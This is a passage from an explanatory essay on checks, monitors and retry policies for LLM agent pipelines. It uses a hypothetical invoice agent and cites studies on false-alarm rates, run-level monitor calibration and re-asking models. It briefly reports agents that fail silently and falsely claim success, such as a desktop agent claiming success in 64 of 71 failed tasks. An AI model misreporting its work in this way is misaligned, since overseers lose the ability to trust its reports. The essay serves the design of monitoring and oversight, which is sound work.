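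Researchers often judge such tests by how often separate runs pick the same best action. For the model Luna, with one attempt per action, the runs agreed 85.4% of the time, but the chosen action succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The runs agreed because every action had failed, leaving all three tied for best. More than half of the 864 attempts failed because the model did not follow the test's protocol, so the experiment is weak evidence about which recovery is better in general.

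Its mathematical point does apply in general. Suppose re-asking fixes a violation 90% of the time and repairing fixes it 80% of the time. If the company tries each once on the same case, re-asking alone succeeds in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, repairing alone succeeds in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, and they tie in the other 74%. If the true rates are 20% and 10%, the figures do not change. A log of winners would therefore look the same in both situations, but in the second the company should send the invoice straight to a person because both methods usually fail.

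Small differences are also hard to establish. When one action was six points better than another, Xu and colleagues' method almost never confirmed a winner, even after 512 attempts per action. The invoice company will have to choose most of its responses by judgement.

### A decision table for the invoice agent

In most cases, the right response to a violation depends on whether the company can undo the step, how much harm a wrong result would do, and how likely the violation is to be real.

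| What the check finds | Can the company undo the step? | Cost of a wrong result | Confidence in the check | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number in an unusual format | Yes | Almost none | Low | Warn |
| Date in words with one possible reading | Yes | Moderate | High for the format | Repair and keep the original |
| "30 days net" in the date field | Yes | Moderate | High | Re-ask and allow an empty value |
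| Total differs from the sum of the line items | Yes, before payment | High | Fairly high | Re-ask once, then escalate |
| Bank account differs from the one on file | No, once the money leaves | Very high | Low, since suppliers change banks | Escalate before payment |
| No approved purchase order | No, once the money leaves | High | High | Halt this invoice |
| Code changed the invoice number between steps | Perhaps not | High, and every invoice may be affected | High | Halt the pipeline |

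The phone rule and the bank-account rule are both often wrong, but only the bank-account rule protects money that the company may never recover. An unreliable check can therefore justify either the mildest response or a person's attention, depending on what it protects. *AgentTether* (2026) applies the same principle to its monitor's sensitivity. The monitor intervenes most readily before destructive actions and least readily when the agent is only gathering information, and it picks the least disruptive response available.

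When an invoice's total doesn't match its line items, the pipeline should ask the model to reread the total and every line item, without suggesting which is wrong. If the figures still disagree, the invoice goes to a person, who may find a discount that the check left out of its sum. In that case, the company should correct the check. If the company finds the mismatch only after payment, asking the model again is pointless because it now needs its money back.

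### More branches to test

This approach is more complicated than halting at every failure. The check on the total now has at least seven possible outcomes instead of two: it passes at once, it passes after the re-ask, the model repeats itself, the model returns a different wrong total, the person approves, the person rejects, or nobody answers. If all 60 checks on an invoice worked this way, the company would have at least 420 outcomes to test instead of 120, and many would occur too rarely for anyone to notice a mistake.

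A sample check in OpenAI's *Guardrails* documentation, meant to stop an agent from doing homework, has its condition reversed, so it halts every request that is not homework. The version in *Guardrails and human review* is correct. Guardrails AI recommends its automatic fixes and re-asks only for simple uses. For complex programs, it advises raising an error and letting the program decide what to do. This is more flexible, but the company has to write and test the branches. It can limit that work by writing one handler for each row of the table and using it for many checks.

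The table also depends on someone correctly predicting the consequences of each violation. Ariane's engineers left horizontal bias unprotected because they relied on how an earlier rocket flew. If the company later starts sending text messages about payments, phone number errors that are harmless now will matter, and someone will have to update the table. Each row needs an owner who reviews it when a new step starts to use the field, and a violation that fits no row should hold the invoice for a person to review.

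People may also stop reading warnings. The engineer who commented out the date rule could have changed it to a warning instead, and the log would have recorded every later "30 days net". That record helps only if somebody reads it before the payment run. If nobody will, the company should either drop the check or give it a response that works without anyone reading the log.

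## How many alarms are right when errors are rare

The decision table for the invoice agent has a column for confidence in each check, which the company has so far filled in by judgement. Stopping at the first violation makes sense only if alarms are usually right, because otherwise most of the work the pipeline stops is good. How often alarms are right depends on the check and on how common errors are.

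### From error rates to precision

Let $b$ be the base rate of the error, $r$ the check's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. Real alarms then make up $rb$ of all outputs and false alarms make up $f(1-b)$, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

Suppose one check in the invoice agent has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, and it examines 10,000 outputs a month. At first, 1% of the outputs contain the error it looks for. Then the company switches to a better model, which makes that error a tenth as often.

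| Per month | Errors in 1% of outputs | Errors in 0.1% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 90 | 9 |
| Valid outputs rejected | 99 | 100 |
| All alarms | 189 | 109 |
| Precision | 48% | 8% |

The check is the same in both columns, but the share of alarms that are right falls from about half to one in twelve. An engineer who sees only the alarms could easily conclude that the check had got worse, even though it now misses one error a month instead of ten.

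When errors are rare, the false-alarm rate affects precision far more than recall does. With errors in 1% of outputs, catching every error would raise precision only from 48% to 50%, while rejecting a tenth as many valid outputs would raise it to 90%. Most alarms are real only if the false-alarm rate is lower than roughly the base rate times the recall. After the switch to the better model, the check would have to reject fewer than one valid output in 1,100.

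Even 8% may be too high, because the calculation keeps recall at 90%. A better model may stop making obvious mistakes but still make subtle ones, which the check is less likely to catch.

### Intrusion detection

The formula is an application of Bayes' theorem. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied it to software that watches computers for break-ins. The paper begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher figure because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

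He then imagines a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two attempted break-ins a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would affect 20 of those records. Even a detector that caught every attempt would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70% and the same false-alarm rate, 58% of the alarms would be real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect detection.

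Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of detectors. Several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, though a few others came close to meeting the requirement. His base rate was an estimate, and he asked for real measurements to replace it.

A later paper, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, notes that acting on every signal is wasteful because so many are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting before responding, which helps if more evidence arrives in the meantime. Suppose a second check with the same error rates also rejects the invoice output. If its mistakes are independent of the first check's, precision at the 0.1% base rate rises from 8% to 89%, although only 81% of errors trigger both alarms. If both checks wrongly reject dates written in words, the second alarm adds no evidence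 when they reject such a date.

### High precision from an agent that usually fails

The same formula explains why some published results look better than they are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents a monitor for silent failures, in which an agent leaves its task unfinished but raises no error and gives a fluent answer. The agent handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. The monitor compares each run's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it works), text and any tool errors with those of runs known to have succeeded, and raises an alarm if the run looks too unusual.

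With its threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the monitor caught 63% of failures, and about 98% of its alarms were right. But the agent had failed in 144 of the 165 runs, so flagging every run would have been right 87% of the time.

A second experiment in the paper shows that such a figure can mean little. Naagarajan and Streif asked another model to judge 660 runs, of which 596 had failed. It gave 640 of them the highest possible failure score, including all 64 successes. If each of those 640 verdicts were an alarm, 90% of the alarms would be right, the same as the share of runs that failed. The probability the judge gave to its verdict did not rank failures above successes either.

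Naagarajan and Streif used the formula above to recalculate the monitor's precision for a lower share of failing runs, keeping its recall and false-alarm rate the same.

| Successful runs flagged | Failures caught | Precision in the test (87% of runs fail) | If 5% of runs fail | If 1% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 98% | 25% | 6% |
| 5% | 58% | 99% | 38% | 10% |

They conclude that such a monitor should rank runs for human review, not replace it. Their corrected figures are rough because the test had only 21 successful runs, so each one changes the measured false-alarm rate by almost five percentage points. The correction also assumes that an agent that fails once in a hundred runs fails in the same ways as one that nearly always fails. The monitor was weaker on failures without a tool error, which may be most of a reliable agent's failures.

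A 1% failure rate does not fit every agent. Many still fail often on long tasks, so alarms about them are more likely to be right. Halting at a violation is therefore easiest to justify for these agents, and becomes harder to justify as they improve, unless the checks improve too.

### Sixty checks on one invoice

Precision describes a single alarm, but a pipeline that halts at the first violation exposes each invoice to all 60 checks. If each check rejects 1% of valid outputs and the checks are independent, the chance that an invoice without any errors gets through all of them is 0.99 multiplied by itself 60 times, about 55%. In general, with $m$ checks,

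$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-f)^m$$

so 45% of fault-free invoices meet at least one false alarm. To keep that figure to 5%, each check could reject only about one valid output in 1,200.

Suppose 2% of invoices contain one error each, and one of the 60 checks would catch it 90% of the time. In a month, the company would have 200 bad invoices, 180 real alarms and about 6,000 false alarms. A pipeline that halted at the first alarm would stop more than 20 good invoices for every bad one. An engineer who compared the 2% error rate with the 1% false-alarm rate could wrongly expect most alarms to be real, because the 2% is a share of invoices and the 1% is a share of checks.

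The 45% holds only if the checks fail independently, and false alarms usually come in clusters. A supplier that writes dates in words may trip the check on the date, the check that the due date comes later, and a check on the payment term. The company still gets about 6,000 false alarms, but on fewer invoices. If each affected invoice had three on average, about 2,000 invoices would be affected, or 20%. The share would be 1% if all 60 checks failed on the same invoices, and 60% if no invoice had more than one false alarm.

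Clustering makes halting less disruptive overall but harder on some suppliers. An invoice with an unusual layout will fail again next month, and its supplier may wait for payment every time. Clustering also means the company cannot calculate the share of invoices affected from the error rates of separate checks and has to count whole invoices instead.

### Calibrating the chance of any false alarm in a run

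Two papers from 2026 set a monitor's threshold by counting whole runs. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, consider a monitor that gives the work a score at every step, such as a second model's estimate of the probability that everything so far is correct or harmless. It raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$. They define the false-alarm risk as the probability that this happens at any step of a run that is in fact safe:

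$$\mathcal{R}(\lambda) = P(s_t < \lambda \text{ at some step } t \mid \text{the run is safe})$$

To set the threshold, a team collects runs that it knows to be good and notes the lowest score in each. A good run sets off a false alarm if its lowest score is below $\lambda$. If $k$ of $n$ good runs would do so, the team raises the threshold as far as it can while

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

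where $\epsilon$ is the largest share of good runs that it is willing to disturb. With 199 correct invoices and a limit of 5%, at most nine may trigger an alarm. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the next invoice being worse than any in the sample. This needs no assumption of independence, because any clustering is already present in the runs the team counted.

The rule keeps the risk within the limit on average over the samples the team might have drawn. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version, in which the risk exceeds the limit for only a small chosen share of samples. This version leads to a lower threshold, so it catches fewer errors, and it usually needs more data.

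On step-by-step solutions to math problems, both versions kept false alarms within their limits. More elaborate monitors, which model the scores at each step separately, caught more wrong solutions but much later than the simple threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through a wrong solution. One of the elaborate monitors exceeded false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% with one of the two models.

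The quality of the score mattered more than the method. With false alarms limited to 30%, monitors that used a model trained to check mathematical steps caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. Monitors that used the solving model's own confidence in its tokens, which takes almost no extra computation, caught about half. A limit on false alarms does not guarantee that a monitor catches anything, because a monitor that never raises an alarm also meets the limit.

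In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent failed 71 of 361 tasks and claimed success in 64 of those, so its own reports rarely revealed its failures. Their monitor tracks signs such as how much text the agent writes, phrases like "going in circles", and screens that differ from those expected based on successful runs. It adds these up as the run proceeds and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold.

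The monitor's threshold was set using only successful runs, so that with 95% confidence no more than 10% of such runs would set off an alarm. The actual share was 6.6%. The monitor detected 42.3% of failures, and half of those detections came at least 31 steps before the run ended. It caught most of the long failures that spanned several applications, but none in the media player or in documents, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently.

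Those figures imply about 30 real alarms and 19 false ones, a precision of roughly 61%. If only 1% of tasks had failed, precision would have been about 6%, even with the false alarm rate within its guaranteed limit. Calibrating over a whole run therefore limits the false alarms that build up across 60 checks, but precision can still be low when errors are rare. The company would know that at most 5% of its good invoices, or 500 a month, would be held, but it would still have to decide whether the errors caught justify holding them.

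The calibration also goes out of date when the model changes. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the model that plans the agent's work with a stronger one, the share of successful runs that set off an alarm tripled at the same threshold. A better model also makes errors rarer, which lowers precision further. If the false-alarm rate of the invoice company's check rose from 1% to 3% as the base rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, precision would fall from 48% to 3%. The company should recalibrate whenever it changes the model, and it needs only correct invoices to do so.

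Most of the invoice agent's checks, such as the date rule, either pass or fail and have no score to adjust. The company can still replay several hundred correct invoices, count how many fail at least one check, and see which checks are responsible. If a few checks cause most of the false alarms, it can repair them or make them only log a warning until the total is within its limit. It should then repeat the count on invoices it has not used, because rules chosen to suit one sample will look better on that sample than on the next.

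### Checks that are wrong themselves

A check written in code raises false alarms on particular kinds of input, not at random as a 1% rate might suggest. The date rule rejects every date in words and accepts every date in digits, so its false-alarm rate is 100% for some suppliers and zero for others. The average depends on which suppliers send invoices that month, and it can jump when a new one arrives.

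It is harder to say how often programmers write such rules. The best-known experiment is Leveson, Cha, Knight and Shimeall (1990), *The Use of Self Checks and Voting in Software Error Detection*. Each of 24 programmers first wrote checks for an aerospace program using only its specification, then added checks to an existing implementation. The researchers ran the modified programs to see what the checks caught. In numerous cases, a check reported an error that did not exist. Some checks that could have caught a real error missed it because they were in the wrong place. The programmers differed greatly in how well they did.

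The experiment also gives a good reason to write checks. They found faults that a comparison of 28 versions of the program on a million random inputs had missed. The researchers thought this was because a check can use a program's internal state, while the comparison used only final results. The check that compares the invoice total with the line items has the same advantage.

The company cannot use one aerospace program from 1990 to estimate what share of its own checks are wrong. But the program is evidence against assuming that a rule written in code is right because it gives the same answer every time. Its programmers had a written specification, which the author of the date rule lacked.

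Some code checks raise no false alarms in tests, which gives a precision of 100% in the formula at any base rate, but their true false-alarm rate may be above zero. If a check passes 300 valid outputs without a false alarm, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 1%, with 95% confidence, which would reduce precision to 8% at a base rate of 0.1%. The company would need about 30,000 valid outputs without a false alarm to be equally sure that the rate is below 0.01%, at which about 90% of alarms would be real. Less evidence is reasonable for a rule that follows from arithmetic, such as debits equalling credits.

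### What the company would have to label

Axelsson guessed his base rates, and the 2026 experiments used benchmarks, where the failure rate depends on which tasks the researchers chose and how good their agent was. To find out whether alarms are usually right in production, someone has to check which production outputs are wrong.

Precision is the easiest measure to obtain, because people have to label only the alarms. In the example with the better model, one check raises 109 alarms a month. If a person examined all of them, the company would know the check's precision to within about five percentage points, which is enough to distinguish 8% from 48%. This requires the pipeline to save each rejected output. If it re-asks the model and keeps only the version that passes, nobody can check whether the original was valid.

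Measuring recall takes many more labels. The check lets through one wrong output a month among nearly 9,900 that pass, so a random sample of 1,000 passed outputs would probably contain no errors. Finding ten would take about 100,000 labels. The company can save work by looking where errors are likely to surface, such as in supplier complaints, returned payments and the monthly comparison with bank statements. It can also plant errors in copies of old invoices and count how many the check catches, although planted errors may be easier to detect than real ones.

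The labels should cover whole invoices as well as single outputs, and record the supplier and model version, so that the company can tell whether false alarms cluster and whether a change of model has altered them. The reviewer should not see the check's verdict before deciding, because knowing that an alarm went off may make them look harder for a mistake. Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen invoices this way would show what percentage of good ones trip at least one of the 60 checks. If it is near 45%, halting at every violation would hold up too many good invoices. If it is 2%, which clustering makes possible, halting would hold up about 200 good invoices a month.

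## When acting on an alarm does more good than harm

Whether 200 delayed invoices a month are too many depends on what the company gains and loses by holding them. An accurate check can do harm if the response to its alarms ruins work that would have been fine, and a check that is usually wrong can still be useful if a mistaken response does almost no harm.

### A threshold from two costs

Let $q$ be the check's precision. Acting on a real alarm saves an amount $S$ compared with ignoring it, and acting on a false alarm loses an amount $L$. Acting pays off on average when the expected saving exceeds the expected loss:

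$$qS > (1-q)L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{L}{S+L}$$

Take the check that raised 109 alarms a month, nine of them real, after the company changed its model. Suppose a person responds to each alarm by comparing the invoice with the page, which costs $6 of staff time. Whether this does more good than harm depends on how much an uncaught error would have cost.

| | Uncaught error costs $300 | Uncaught error costs $60 |
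|---|---|---|
| Saving per real alarm | $294 | $54 |
| Precision needed | 2% | 10% |
| Saved on 9 real alarms | $2,646 | $486 |
| Lost on 100 false alarms | $600 | $600 |
| Monthly result | +$2,046 | −$114 |

The check's precision is 8% in both columns, so about eleven out of twelve alarms are false. The company should still investigate every alarm if wrong payments are expensive, but it loses a little money by investigating if suppliers usually notice the mistake and send the payment back.

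The same condition sets a limit on false alarms. With base rate $b$ and recall $r$, acting pays off as long as the false-alarm rate stays below

$$f^* = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{rS}{L}$$

which is 4.4% in the first column and 0.8% in the second. The check's actual rate is 1%. Both $S$ and $L$ depend on the response, so one check can be worth acting on in one way and not in another.

### Robots that have to reset

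*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) made this calculation for simulated robot arms. Two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, turned camera images and a written instruction into movements, and each attempt at a task could last 220 steps. Monitors checked for signs of failure.

Ordinary logs cannot show what would have happened if the robot had responded differently to an alarm. The researchers therefore saved the complete state of the robot and the simulator at regular points, then restored each saved state and ran it forward many times. They compared letting the robot continue against running a scripted recovery, in which it froze, released what it was holding if necessary, and drew back before trying again. They recorded 1,562 attempts, of which 262 failed, and ran the simulation forward 128,340 times from 10,083 saved points.

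In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 66 attempts failed. Only 14 of them included a point from which the robot had a good chance of succeeding by continuing, but 33 included a point from which it had a good chance using the scripted recovery. In a test of a deliberately weakened version of the same model, the script did worse than continuing. Of 87 failures, 51 were recoverable by continuing and 41 with the script.

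They then calculated the value of a simpler response, which is to stop the robot, reset the scene and start over. Their formula has the same form as the one above:

$$f^* = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{r\,c\,(T-t)}{\Delta + C}$$

Here $c$ is the cost of one step, $T$ is the length of a failed attempt, and $t$ is the step at which the alarm goes off, so $c(T-t)$ is the time saved by stopping a failing attempt early. The denominator is the loss from one false alarm. $\Delta$ is the cost of a reset, less the time the interrupted attempt would still have needed, and $C$ is the expected cost of completing the task from a fresh start without a monitor. The researchers measured all costs in resets and assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset.

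| | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that fail | 13.7% | 11.4% |
| Break-even false-alarm rate, ideal detector | 2.8–3.3% | 2.0–2.4% |
| Break-even false-alarm rate, real monitor | 1.01% | 0.45% |
| Measured false-alarm rate, real monitor | 7.25% | 7.04% |

Even a detector that catches every failure at the first step does more good than harm only if it raises very few false alarms. A failed attempt ends in a reset anyway, so stopping it early saves only time, equivalent to at most 0.23 resets. A false alarm throws away an attempt that would have succeeded, a loss equivalent to about 1.24 resets. Successful attempts also outnumber failures by about six to one, so there are many more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch a failure.

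The real monitor in the table raised an alarm when the robot's hand had barely moved for some time. On OpenVLA-OFT it caught 88% of failures, but on average only at step 133, when most of the time had passed. The researchers had set its threshold to give 5% false alarms, but the rate was higher on new attempts. Using the monitor added 0.08 resets per completed task compared with using none. A plain timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 did almost as well as no monitor.

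In the study's main tests, no monitor clearly did better than having no monitor, although the same monitors looked good on the usual measures of accuracy and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. Replacing the reset with the scripted recovery cut the excess cost to between a third and a thirteenth of its original size, but still no monitor was clearly worthwhile. In a harder test where 34% of attempts failed, one monitor lowered the cost slightly.

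These figures come from a simulator, and every failure was a timeout, so a failed attempt never broke anything. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also chose the cost of a reset themselves. For the monitor in the table, the conclusion held on OpenVLA-OFT when a successful attempt cost from a twentieth to half as much as a reset.

The formula also applies to language-model agents, but the limit of 2% to 3% does not. If an agent has changed nothing outside the pipeline, discarding its output requires only another model call. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes FailFast–RestartSmart, a system that abandons unpromising runs and starts again. The system reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%, which would have been far too high for the robots. A wrong payment is also worse than lost time, so catching one prevents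 more harm. Both differences raise the break-even rate.

An invoice agent that has already emailed the supplier is closer to the robot, because it can no longer start over without consequences. Two of the robot results also apply to any agent. An alarm that comes after the payment does little good, however accurate it is. The more reliable the agent, the lower the false-alarm rate must be for acting on alarms to do more good than harm. If the robots failed in only 1% of attempts, even the ideal detector would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.2%.

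### Interventions that spoil successful runs

After a false alarm, the robot loses one attempt and tries again from a clean start. A language model that receives a false alarm halfway through a task may carry on from there and do worse. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small critic model to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Given one failing and one successful example, the critic assigned the higher risk to the failing one 94% of the time. When it put the risk above 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning.

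On questions that require combining facts from several documents, an agent using the model MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64% of the time without the critic and at most 38.5% of the time with it. No version of the critic improved GLM-4.7's success rate, and even the best version lowered Qwen-3-8B's by two percentage points. On simulated household tasks, a warning raised Qwen's success rate from only 5.8% to 8.6%.

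In one example, an agent was asked which "Roseanne" star appears in *Scream 2* and had the answer, Laurie Metcalf, at once. The critic intervened at the first step, so the agent began a search, which triggered another intervention. The agent used up all its steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. All the harm that Vasudev and colleagues traced came from interrupting agents that would have answered correctly within their first two steps.

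A better critic would not have helped much. Qwen's success rate was 57% with no intervention, 51% with the critic, and 49% with random interventions made as often as the critic's. The researchers calculated that intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have gained four to eight points, while running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have gained seven to eleven.

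Let $g$ be the share of failing runs that the intervention rescues and $h$ the share of successful runs that it ruins. If a rescue and a ruined run matter equally, intervening in this way helps only when the agent's failure rate $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{h}{g+h}$$

For MiniMax, $g$ was 12% and $h$ was 35% across two sets of tasks, so intervening would have helped only if the agent failed more than 74% of the time. On the document questions it failed 36% of the time. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates on about 50 tasks before turning on any intervention. In their own trial on the household tasks, the threshold was 82% and the failure rate was 89%, which correctly predicted a small gain. But only about five in every 50 ordinary runs succeeded, so the estimate of $h$ was very rough.

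Some of these changes happen by chance, because an agent that attempts a task twice may succeed only once. If picking the better of two ordinary runs raises Qwen's success from 57% to 68%, then about 11 tasks in 100 fail on the first run and succeed on the second, and about as many do the reverse. In one comparison of 100 tasks, the critic's interventions were followed by 11 ruined runs and seven rescued runs. Rerunning the agent without a critic could have ruined just as many, but chance cannot explain MiniMax's 25-point loss.

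### Asking a model to reconsider a correct answer

Re-asking the model is the most common intervention in agent pipelines, and the same threshold applies to it. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 models answer questions and then revise their answers without any new information. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on grade-school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. Some models improved greatly. Llama-3.1-8B got only 17% of the mathematics questions right at first and gained 25 points, even though revision made 19% of its correct answers wrong.

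The larger Llama-3.1-70B is a more useful example for the invoice company because most of its initial answers were right. On the reading questions, revision fixed 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its correct ones. Its accuracy still fell, because it started with 2,921 correct answers and only 349 wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if more than 13% of the initial answers are wrong, but only 10.7% were.

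If the company re-asks the agent only when a check fails, whether re-asking does more good than harm depends on the share of alarms that are real. Suppose the invoice agent fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones at the same rates as Llama-3.1-70B.

| Per month | Errors in 1% of outputs | Errors in 0.1% of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the check | 48% | 8% |
| Wrong outputs that a re-ask fixes | 31 | 3 |
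| Valid outputs that a re-ask spoils | 5 | 5 |

Re-asking is clearly worthwhile with the old model but does more harm than good with the better one, even though the check is the same. These rates come from reading questions, so they are only an illustration. The comparison also assumes that a spoiled output is as bad as an error the check would have caught.

The spoiled share can be much higher than 5.4% if the check's rule is wrong, as with the credit note rejected for its negative total. The model either keeps giving the correct answer until the retries run out or changes it to a wrong one that passes. A second model that occasionally misjudges an answer does less damage, because the correct answer will probably pass the next time.

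How easily a model gives up a correct answer also depends on whether it can see that answer. According to *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a bare note with wrong advice left 27.6% of correct answers wrong on borderline questions, compared with 5.2% without advice. When the model could see its earlier answer in full, the same kind of note changed only 1.9% of correct answers. But seeing the earlier answer also made mistakes harder to correct. A bare correct note then fixed 23.3% of wrong answers, and a correct note with reasons fixed 71.4%. A wrong note with reasons still made 20.5% of correct answers wrong, compared with 40.2% when the model could not see its earlier answer. A re-ask should therefore include the earlier output and the evidence against it, and the company has to be sure that the evidence is right.

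A model that judges its own answers and revises only those it thinks are wrong can still break correct ones. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), eight models followed this procedure. They broke 10.9% of the answers that had been correct and fixed 6.2% of those that had been wrong. Judging each answer nine times, and revising it only if it was judged wrong every time, lowered these rates to 6.0% and 3.5%.

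The harm came mostly from loops that ended without a clear result. When the model reached the limit without accepting any of its revisions, 77.4% of the initially correct answers ended up wrong. Samanta and colleagues therefore went back to the first answer in these cases, and the system then fixed more answers than it broke. The invoice agent could also return its first answer, with a flag that the check never passed.

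A judge from a different model family may also help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 models solve problems and judge their own and one another's solutions, then estimated how much accuracy would improve if a system kept generating answers until the judge accepted one. The estimated gain was largest with a judge from another family and smallest when a model judged its own answers. Strong models were especially likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family.

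A pipeline can't detect this kind of damage from its own pass rate. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of outputs a judge accepts can keep rising while the share that is correct falls, because a repair may turn a valid output into a wrong one that the judge prefers. The paper's rule is to stop repairing once the estimated probability that the current output is valid reaches $g/(g+h)$. This is equivalent to the threshold above, which is stated in terms of the probability that the output is wrong. On grade-school mathematics under conditions chosen to be difficult, the share of correct answers was 60.6 percentage points higher with this rule than with always repairing five times.

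### Recomputed totals and named checks

Acting on an alarm gives better results when the check rests on arithmetic and the response identifies what failed. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) studied small agents that gather figures with tools and report a total. One check recomputed the total from the tool results the agent had received. Dubey compared it with a statistical monitor that learns what successful runs look like and flags unusual ones.

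| | Recomputed total | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 60% | 54% |
| False alarms in 63 valid runs | 0 | 11 |

The two caught about the same share of failures, but only the monitor interrupted valid work. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share caught to 96%. Dubey wrote these checks after looking at failures in the same runs, which could have made the results look better than they should. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms in 64 valid runs. They raised no false alarms in all 127 valid runs combined, but the true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%.

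For the repair test, Dubey took 55 failed runs, returned each to the point where the agent had finished gathering facts, and had the agent continue with different messages.

| What the agent received | Failed runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing new, only another attempt | 16% |
| An instruction to check its work | 36% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| The finding, with the figures | 36% |
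| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Luck alone achieves the 16%, so only success above that rate counts as repair. After a correction for testing five messages, only the message naming the failed check was clearly better than another plain attempt. Adding the figures did not help further, though 26 of the 55 messages with figures contained the correct total. Over all 120 runs, naming the check raised success from 52% to 73%.

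The checks never flagged a correct run, so no correct run became wrong. The experiment supports making false alarms rare, but it does not measure $h$, because it never repaired a valid output after a false alarm. Such repairs caused the harm in the other studies.

The study has other limits. It has one author, the tasks are narrow and partly use mock tools, and most of the agents ran on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A check that recomputes a total cannot detect a wrong figure supplied by a tool. The statistical monitor, after learning from one model's runs, did no better than chance on another's until Dubey recalibrated it on that model. The check that recomputes totals needed no recalibration and caught all 110 of the second model's failures.

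Research on other tasks gives mixed results on whether naming the failed check is enough. For coding agents, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports that naming the failing tests once achieved as much as about three rounds of insisting. The repair round also increased the share of working features that broke, by three to nine percentage points. In the text adventure described earlier, *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* found that identifying the failed command was not enough without a list of valid ones. The player probably needed the list because it did not know which commands the game would accept, whereas Dubey's agents already had every figure they needed. Naming the check may therefore be enough when the invoice total is wrong, though it was not for the date format.

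### Testing the response along with the check

Two outputs with the same risk of failure may need different responses. Suppose a model extracts data from two invoices, and in each case the total does not match the line items. In the first, the model has misread a clear figure, and asking it again will probably fix the error. In the second, the invoice's second page is missing, so asking again won't help.

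Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, compared possible responses to a predicted failure by restoring agents to earlier states and trying each one. Among household tasks with a high predicted risk of failure, handing over to an expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%. Better calibration of the risk score cannot separate these cases, because they have the same score. The researchers trained a controller on whether handing over had helped. On 300 new tasks, it handed over to a stronger model less often than a risk-based controller (35% of tasks versus 48%) and succeeded more often (45% versus 37%). The advantage was small on two sets of reasoning problems.

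Whether a check helps can also depend on the agent's model. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), a program requested each search result twice and discarded it if the two copies differed too much. The check let through no corrupted results, but it accepted only about half of all results even when 30% were corrupted, so it must have discarded many good ones. When 70% were corrupted, the check raised a Qwen agent's score by 5.9 points and lowered a Llama agent's by 4.8.

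The invoice company can measure how often a re-ask spoils a correct output or fixes a wrong one without waiting for alarms. It can send 500 past outputs known to be correct back to the model, each with the message that a failed check would produce, and count how many come back wrong. The same test on 100 known errors gives the share that a re-ask fixes. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) recommends judging an alarm by whether the action it triggers fixes the failure, and comparing actions at equal numbers of attempts, so the company should also rerun both groups without any message. If the re-ask spoils 5% of the correct outputs and fixes 35% of the wrong ones, the company should re-ask only for checks whose alarms are real more than about one time in eight. For the other checks, it can log the failure or send the invoice to a person, depending on what an uncaught error would cost.

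## Whether retries repair failures or multiply their cost

If a re-ask also fails, the pipeline can keep trying up to its retry limit, and the same limit often covers failures with different causes. The supplier database may be overloaded for a minute, or the model may misread a figure by chance. The company's own check may also reject a valid output, as the date rule did, and keep rejecting it.

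Waiting before retrying helps when a database is overloaded, since it will probably recover. Waiting doesn't help when the model has misread a figure, but resampling, in which the model generates a new output from the same input, may correct the error. Neither method helps when the check itself is wrong.
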